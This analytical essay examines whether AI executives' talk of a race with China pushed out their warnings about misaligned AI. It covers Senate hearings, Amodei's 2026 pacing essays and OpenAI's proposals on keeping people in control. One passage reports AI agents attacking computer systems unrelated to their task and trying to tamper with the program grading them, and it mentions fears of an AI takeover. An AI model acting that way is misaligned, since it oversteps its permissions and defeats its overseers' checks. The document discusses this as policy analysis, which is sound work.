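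His change of mind about licences is hard to reconcile with his forecasts. In 2023 he told Senator Mazie Hirono that existing models did not need a licensing agency but that systems approaching AGI would. In 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI before Trump left office. By his own earlier reasoning, the need for licences had become more urgent. He may have decided that competition mattered more, that licences would not work, or that asking for them had become politically hopeless.

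Altman hardly named China at either hearing. He said the word once in 2023, and in 2025 he did not use it in his written statement or in his answers to the first ten senators who questioned him. Cruz had already defined the race as one against China, so Altman didn't need to. When Cruz asked which country was ahead, Altman answered that the American models were the best, but not by "a huge amount of time". Fox Business reported this as a caveat that the Chinese Communist Party was not far behind. Altman argued for winning the race at the 2025 hearing, which was called "Winning the AI Race", so his few mentions of China don't show that he had lost interest in it.

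At the 2025 hearing, senators gave Altman few openings to talk about losing control of AI. Tim Sheehy joked that he slept better about "Terminator and Skynet", the killer machines of the films, knowing that the witnesses were in charge. Tiber Creek Group's summary of the hearing, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), lists nine topics, from export controls to wireless connectivity, but not loss of control. Lisa Blunt Rochester did ask about using AI responsibly and honouring OpenAI's charter, according to her office's *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman During Commerce Hearing* (2025). In that charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.

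Amy Klobuchar was the only senator who attended both the 2023 and 2025 hearings. She questioned Altman about election misinformation and payment for news in 2023, and about risk-based rules and false answers from chatbots in 2025. Neither exchange touched on misalignment or China. Marcus, a witness in 2023, had raised long-term risk when Altman did not, but the 2025 witnesses all came from companies that sell AI, chips or computing power.

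Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, saw a "notable shift in posture" by Altman and some other industry leaders. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, described the senators as "largely friendly and deferential". Both are right, and the senators' friendliness and deference may partly explain the shift.

The clearest thing to disappear between the two hearings was Altman's request for licences and compulsory tests, including a test of whether models could escape. The race argument helped to discredit that request, at least in Cruz's question. But Altman had said so little about misalignment in 2023 that talk of China could not have displaced much of it. The hearings are therefore better evidence that race talk weakened the case for safety rules than that it replaced warnings about misaligned AI.

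### Altman, Amodei and Huang

If talk of China drives out talk of misalignment, the executives who say most about China should say least about misalignment. Altman's Senate appearances roughly fit this pattern. Amodei's record does not, because he asked for both tighter chip controls and compulsory tests for loss of control in a June 2026 essay. He testified before Blumenthal's subcommittee in July 2023, and Abiri borrows that testimony's division of AI's dangers into near, medium and long term, placing uncontrollable AGI among the long-term dangers.

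Huang, who wants to sell chips to China, has warned of neither China nor misaligned AI, so fear of China cannot have displaced a warning from him about misalignment. Similarly, Google barely mentioned China in its 2025 advice to the White House and still did not discuss loss of control. Silence about misalignment evidently has other causes.

Three executives are too few to establish a pattern, and Amodei may be unusual. Anthropic grew out of alarm at OpenAI's pace, so he would have trouble explaining the company's purpose if he stopped talking about the danger. Still, his example shows that an executive can make the race argument in Washington without giving up the older warning about misaligned AI.

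### Text counts and survey experiments

The clearest word count comes from the companies' advice to the White House in March 2025, in which OpenAI mentioned China far more often than Anthropic or Google did. It shows who relied on the race argument, but it covers only one month, so it cannot show whether talk of China displaced talk of misaligned AI. A better test would compare one company's answers to similar government requests before and after 2024, counting passages about losing control of AI as well as those about China. Nobody appears to have published such a count.

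An older comparison suggests that the attention to existential threats from AI in 2023 was unusual. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019), published four years before the Statement on AI Risk, examined 21 sets of guidelines from governments, companies and researchers. Privacy and accountability each appeared in 17 of them, and about a third dealt with military uses, an arms race or similar problems. None discussed existential threats from AI, although Hagendorff generally did not count isolated mentions. If the attention in 2023 was a brief peak after the release of ChatGPT, some decline was likely regardless of what anyone said about China.

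No published survey experiment appears to test whether reading about China changes support for AI safety rules, either. Researchers could easily run one by showing half of a random sample a paragraph about Chinese progress in AI and the other half a neutral paragraph of the same length, then asking everyone whether the government should require safety tests before a model's release. A third group could read about both China and loss of control, which would show whether reading about China weakens the effect of reading about loss of control. The results would describe public opinion, though, and an executive speaking to senators may respond to different pressures.

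### Other explanations for the change

Several other things could have made executives quieter about misalignment. They had more to sell. By May 2025 ChatGPT had over 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI was promoting a $500 billion data centre project, which would be easier to finance if investors weren't worried about extinction. Executives also had more reason to fear lawsuits, in which plaintiffs could quote their warnings against them, and Hawley had proposed at the 2023 hearing that Congress make it easier to sue AI companies. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him then left. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, resigned, so fewer people inside the company were pressing the subject. Executives who talked of doom also risked ridicule, as Sheehy's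 joke illustrates. Hagendorff had written in 2019 that "real" experts generally found the idea of strong AI "rather absurd".

All of this happened between Altman's two Senate appearances or was under way by the second, so comparing the two hearings cannot separate these causes from the race argument. A month-by-month record of what each executive said, and to whom, would separate them better. If the board crisis or the resignations were responsible, the change should be abrupt and mostly confined to OpenAI. If executives feared lawsuits, they should be cautious everywhere except in documents such as share prospectuses, where the law requires them to disclose risks. If they were protecting sales, they should be quietest when raising money or launching products. If ridicule was the cause, independent scientists should have gone quiet too, and the effect should fade once AI systems cause serious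 incidents.

If the race argument pushed out talk of misaligned AI, we would expect executives to have dropped the subject mainly in Washington, and most of all after news of Chinese progress, such as the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. We would expect them to have kept discussing it with audiences that had no stake in beating China. Drafts and internal emails could show whether anyone removed a warning because they thought it might help China.

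A single commercial motive could also explain both the rise in talk of China and the decline in talk of misalignment. A company that wants fewer rules may stop mentioning loss of control, because that invites rules, and start mentioning China as an argument against them. It would not necessarily return to misalignment if it stopped talking about China. The executives' renewed warnings in 2026 offer another test of whether talk of China pushed out talk of misalignment, because they came while the rivalry with China continued.

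## What happened to the China argument when executives asked to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies asked for slower progress, while the rivalry with China went on as before. If an executive argued for beating China and warned about AI escaping human control in the same text, that would refute the claim that race framing leaves no room for concern about misalignment. The China argument could still limit how much caution executives are willing to ask for.

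### The weeks before Amodei's essay

Employees at AI companies asked for a slowdown before their employers did. In July 2026, 1,324 of them signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI. Anthropic backed the letter, and Amodei later used the same phrase for his own plan.

The pressure grew in early September, when Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, published widely read posts warning that AI development was accelerating dangerously, according to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). OpenAI then published a long text in favour of compulsory national safety requirements, the Associated Press reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026).

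Warnings about China were just as strong that week. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race, and that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away from the United States on AI (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Four days later, Amodei cited Bessent with approval in an essay where he asked the industry to slow down.

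### Amodei's two reasons and three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei asks companies to slow down but not stop, and expects progress "will still seem fast". He says two things changed his mind.

Amodei writes that AI progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models now help to develop their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He thinks that if nobody restrains this process, it could advance too fast for people to understand and control the results.

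The other is the incident that affected Hugging Face, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to interfere with the program that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei argues that a more capable group with the same degree of misalignment could cause a catastrophe, and he worries that one could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He also says that similar, less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

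His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as the finished model. Huamani adds that they would get offices, badges and company laptops. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to this step at once.
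2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of these agreements are legally difficult. Competition law, for instance, generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

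The plan was a clear change of position. In January 2026 Amodei had argued that slowing down was impossible because autocracies would carry on, as Puel (2026) reminded French readers in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. He still held that argument in September, but used it to decide how far democracies could slow down.

### China as a limit on the slowdown

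Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because slowing down more could let those projects pull ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply from a writer on education and AI, quotes his reasoning at length. Amodei thinks that Chinese projects will run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Even if they avoid those risks, he says, they will be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He renewed his request for chip controls and also asked Washington to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad, as Stan reported.

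This is direct evidence against the claim that race framing excludes misalignment. In one sentence, Amodei fears both a Chinese AI that nobody controls and a Chinese AI that obeys its government. He had written only about the second in his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek. He also did not soften his tone on China. A few days later he told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China", a remark Shultz quotes.

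The China argument no longer keeps misalignment out of Amodei's essay, but limiting the slowdown to the American lead may leave too little time to address the problem. He hopes slowing down could give researchers an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. In May, Anthropic had estimated the lead at "at least several months". If it was close to that minimum, companies that slowed down by no more than their lead would gain well under a year. They could gain more only if chip controls widened the lead or China slowed down too.

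In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) objects to measuring the American advantage in months. He argues that compute is the advantage that matters, and that the US has about nine times as much of it as China. As AI takes over more research, a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and experiments at once. It can also put more AI workers into its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. He concludes that pacing might slow the US only slightly overall, or not at all.

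Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. This seems likely to narrow the gap but not close it. If four American companies split nine units of compute equally, each would have 2.25 units, compared with one unit for a united Chinese project. He also considers the possibility that export controls fail, which would be more serious because his argument depends on the ratio of American to Chinese compute.

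A slowdown would also leave part of the American advantage in compute unused, because compute speeds up research mainly when AI does the research, which is what Amodei wants to restrain. The US could still use that compute to speed up again quickly if China broke an agreement, but having it in reserve would not stop China from closing the gap in the meantime.

*America First*, an essay in an online newsletter, offers a different reason why slowing down need not help China. It suggests that if American companies coordinated their pace, progress in open models from other countries would probably slow too. This is plausible to the extent that foreign developers learn from American models, since they cannot copy a model that nobody has released. The essay, which calls its own argument speculative, also proposes that companies could delay releasing new capabilities without slowing their internal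 work nearly as much. This would preserve the lead but do much less to prevent loss of control, because a company can lose control of a model it uses only internally, and an AI system that helps build its successor does so before the successor is released.

### What the other executives agreed to

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that, within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace. He described their new position as safety before growth, "even at a cost", but their commitments were narrower than that.

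Altman replied to Amodei the same day in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote. He said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks and would also give independent evaluators the same access as its employees. He did not mention China. Musk's reply, "Dario is right", contained no commitment.

Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, and any later agreement to slow down would need such checks. But a company could admit evaluators and still train its next model at full speed. Puel wrote that no laboratory had previously committed to acting alone in this way, and described the measures as modest.

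OpenAI had made a bigger change a few days earlier. In March 2025 it had asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. Now it wanted compulsory national requirements and backed state legislation that "strengthens the broader AI safety ecosystem", as Huamani reported. That wording lets OpenAI decide which state laws qualify. Even so, the company was asking for binding AI rules after using China as an argument against them.

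Huamani found that some technology leaders bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Their objection is a claim about their companies' competence, not about China, and the incidents Amodei lists are evidence against that claim.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but does not think the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The company was preparing to go public, claimed a potential market of $30 trillion and had been profitable for two quarters in a row.

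A slowdown that held every company to the same pace could help the leader stay in front. Amodei comes close to admitting this when he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". His proposal is therefore weaker evidence of sacrifice than the same proposal from a company in third place. But a leader also has the most to lose if it slows down and its competitors do not, so it is unsurprising that Amodei wants rules for everyone. Karpf's objection is a good reason to have a government set the pace, but it is not evidence that the pace is safe.

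### Opponents use the race argument against the executives

After executives had spent two years telling politicians that caution would let China win, politicians and commentators made the same argument to them. Trump published many posts on his platform Truth Social in the week after the essay, and Leavy (2026) took his side in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published in the online magazine UnHerd. Even before the essay, according to ChinaTechNews, Trump had warned about China to discourage people from slowing AI or restricting data centres.

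Amodei could not easily dismiss the objection, because he had made it himself in January. It is a strong argument against one country stopping altogether while its rival continues. It is weaker against his proposal, which would slow companies down only as far as the American lead allows and would also restrict China's access to chips.

His critics could still reply that nobody knows the exact size of the lead. Suppose officials believe the US is nine months ahead and let companies use all nine, when the true lead is five. China would then end up four months ahead. Officials could guard against this by using only part of the estimated lead, but then researchers would get even less time. Anyone who accepts Amodei's limit has to choose between these risks, and better evidence about Chinese progress makes the choice easier.

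Within weeks, Bessent, whose warning Amodei had endorsed, was promoting the alert system for AI incidents. He did not treat the rivalry as a reason to avoid China. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) described the countries as racing to build the most powerful AI and "facing shared risks". Evidently, a senior official in a government committed to winning the race could also work on the dangers both sides face.

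### Beijing's response

China's commerce ministry saw the essay as confirmation that Washington wanted "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan said the ministry was treating an executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, said Amodei accepted that cooperation with China would eventually be necessary but was trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) focused on the commercial motive.

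Liu Shaoshan, of the Shenzhen Institute, made a more general point, which Stan considered the sharpest. He said that once people describe AI as something that will settle national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company stops being an ordinary technology company and becomes "strategic infrastructure". This helps explain the ministry's reaction. Amodei had said publicly that his products could decide the balance of power, so Chinese officials had some reason to read his essay as a statement about American power.

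These objections all concern chips, markets and American intentions. Amodei had written mainly about AI systems that nobody could control, but his demands on China gave officials an easy way to reject the essay without discussing that danger. The crowding out happened in the response to the essay, which had raised both subjects. But state media might have attacked any American plan that year, and the hostile reception did not prevent Xi from agreeing to an alert channel later in the month.

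Distrust of Anthropic extended beyond officials. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a blog post that spread widely in China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates part of it. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI run efficiently on chips, and he expected AI to write them as well as he could within six to twelve months. He kept working, writing "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race," because other companies would build the same systems even if he stopped.

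OpenAI had reasoned in much the same way in 2023. Liu also did not trust OpenAI or Anthropic to make the best AI cheap and available to everyone, and he especially did not want Anthropic to control it. One man's blog is weak evidence of Chinese opinion, and the arms race he describes is between companies. Still, his post shows how a lead that Amodei regards as time for safety can look to someone on the side that is behind. Some Americans reacted similarly. Shultz accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying that he was doing so.

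### Whether Amodei's essay contradicts itself

Bauschard agrees that the US cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but he finds Amodei's argument inconsistent. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but according to Bauschard, when he turns to China he assumes that ordinary states will keep control of the same systems. Bauschard says that Amodei imagines "a technological revolution without a corresponding political revolution".

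This is not quite an accurate description of the passage on China. Amodei first says that Chinese projects will run alignment risks, then considers what happens "even if they avoid those risks". He raises the military danger only in the second case.

Amodei contradicts himself about the United States. He writes that American companies are "carefully preventing" alignment risks, yet one of his two reasons for slowing down is that an American company's agents had run out of control, and he adds that the problem exists across the industry. If American developers were already preventing these risks with enough care, he would have little reason to write the essay. He may mean that American companies are more careful than Chinese ones, which is defensible, but being more careful would not make it safe for them to win the race.

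Bauschard also asks what the US is supposed to lead in. One country may have the best model while the other has more robots, factories or engineers, and drones need minerals, energy and supply chains as well as software. This matters because Amodei uses the lead to decide how long companies may slow down, and a single figure can't settle that if the answer depends on the ability in question. If China could dominate militarily by making more drones, a better American model might not help much, so delaying it by six months might change little. If the danger is a sudden advantage in cyberattacks, the same delay could be decisive.

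Finally, Bauschard worries about how China would respond to an overwhelming American lead. He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine Foreign Policy, which said that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A wider lead gives the US more time for safety work, but it may also give China a reason to act sooner. Amodei's plan depends on gaining that time without provoking China, and coordination with Beijing is the only one of his steps that could reduce the risk of provocation.

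### The two proposals of November

On 18 November Altman told the New York Times that control of the future could pass to AI "by accident or design", as EconoTimes paraphrased him in *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). He and Greg Brockman agreed that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea", but differed on the risks and safeguards. In his 2024 op-ed, Altman had asked only which people would control AI.

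OpenAI published its answer, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November under the names of Altman and Brockman. It looks at AI from commercial, national and human perspectives. From the commercial perspective, competition is good because it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. From the national perspective, countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, which OpenAI ties to their security. The text opens with the central demand of the human perspective, that people should stay in control. OpenAI treats this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

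*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes two principles, that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold of capability. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want AI laboratories to agree on the limits.

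These principles revive the proposal for an agreed limit on capabilities, which OpenAI made in 2023 and Altman left out of his 2024 op-ed. A limit on everyone's AI is the kind of third option the op-ed ruled out. Altman returned to it while still holding that nations have a stake in the most capable systems.

Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The word "evolving" partly supports his criticism, because whoever sets a limit could raise it whenever it became inconvenient. If countries need the most capable AI for their security, a government will want to raise the limit as soon as a rival approaches it. The requirement to demonstrate safeguards is more promising, since a rival's progress does not make an unsafe model safer. But that requirement would restrain a developer only if someone else judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

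Amodei's second essay, from the same month, gives that job to the law. Amodei proposes five elements for federal legislation:

- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators;
- speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- pacing of frontier AI in general.

Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. He therefore rejects the bargain other companies had sought with the China argument, in which a federal rule would replace state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him with approval on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

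He is no less worried about China than before. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and his first reason is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In September he described global coordination as something to attempt with authoritarian governments in general. In November he named China, saying the US should pursue safety agreements with it "while also holding the line on export controls". He supports three bills to tighten those controls, but he also welcomed the White House's hotline with China for reporting incidents.

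According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers the objection that slowing down helps China by saying that the US has other ways of restraining China, must balance that worry against the need for safety, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees with all of this but disputes Amodei's belief that Anthropic can best improve the industry by leading it. He thinks Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, and that this encourages others to race as well.

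Both companies combine national competition with limits on AI. OpenAI treats national interest as one of three perspectives and would set limits through an agreement between laboratories. Amodei cites China as the reason not to pause and the reason for export controls, and would have Congress set the limits on American companies. He emphasizes the rivalry more than OpenAI does and also asks for stronger domestic rules, which suggests that fear of China does not necessarily weaken concern about controlling AI.

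### Whether China had been holding the warnings back

The timing of the executives' renewed warnings about misalignment is much easier to explain by developments in AI than by changes in the US–China race. If talk of China had silenced the warnings, one would expect them to return when that talk died down, but it had not. Only days before the essay, Bessent had warned that nothing else would matter if China pulled away. Amodei gave faster AI research and an incident at an American company as his reasons, and he did not suggest that China had become weaker or friendlier.

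Race talk may still have crowded out the subject earlier, since a serious incident can force a topic back into public debate even when another topic had been keeping it out. We can't tell from the September episode whether this happened or whether, more simply, executives had said less about misalignment in earlier years because there was less to report.

Amodei is also a poor subject for the test, because he had never stopped warning about misalignment for long. Altman is a better one. In May 2025 he told senators that heavy-handed prior approval would be "disastrous" for the race. By November 2026 he wanted developers to prove that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each level of capability. That is close to prior approval, although he wanted laboratories to agree on the limits. China was still a strong competitor, so either Altman had come to think the danger was greater,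 or the race had never been as decisive a reason as he made it sound in 2025. His public statements fit both explanations.

The credibility of the new warnings also depends on what the companies give up. A company risks little by endorsing a law it expects Congress not to pass, and admitting evaluators takes away some of its privacy but doesn't slow it down. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, who has followed the company closely, finds that it only sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators and says it has taken first steps towards voluntarily following the rest of its proposed framework. Following the framework's speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be stronger evidence of commitment, because a company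 that obeyed it while its competitors did not would fall behind.
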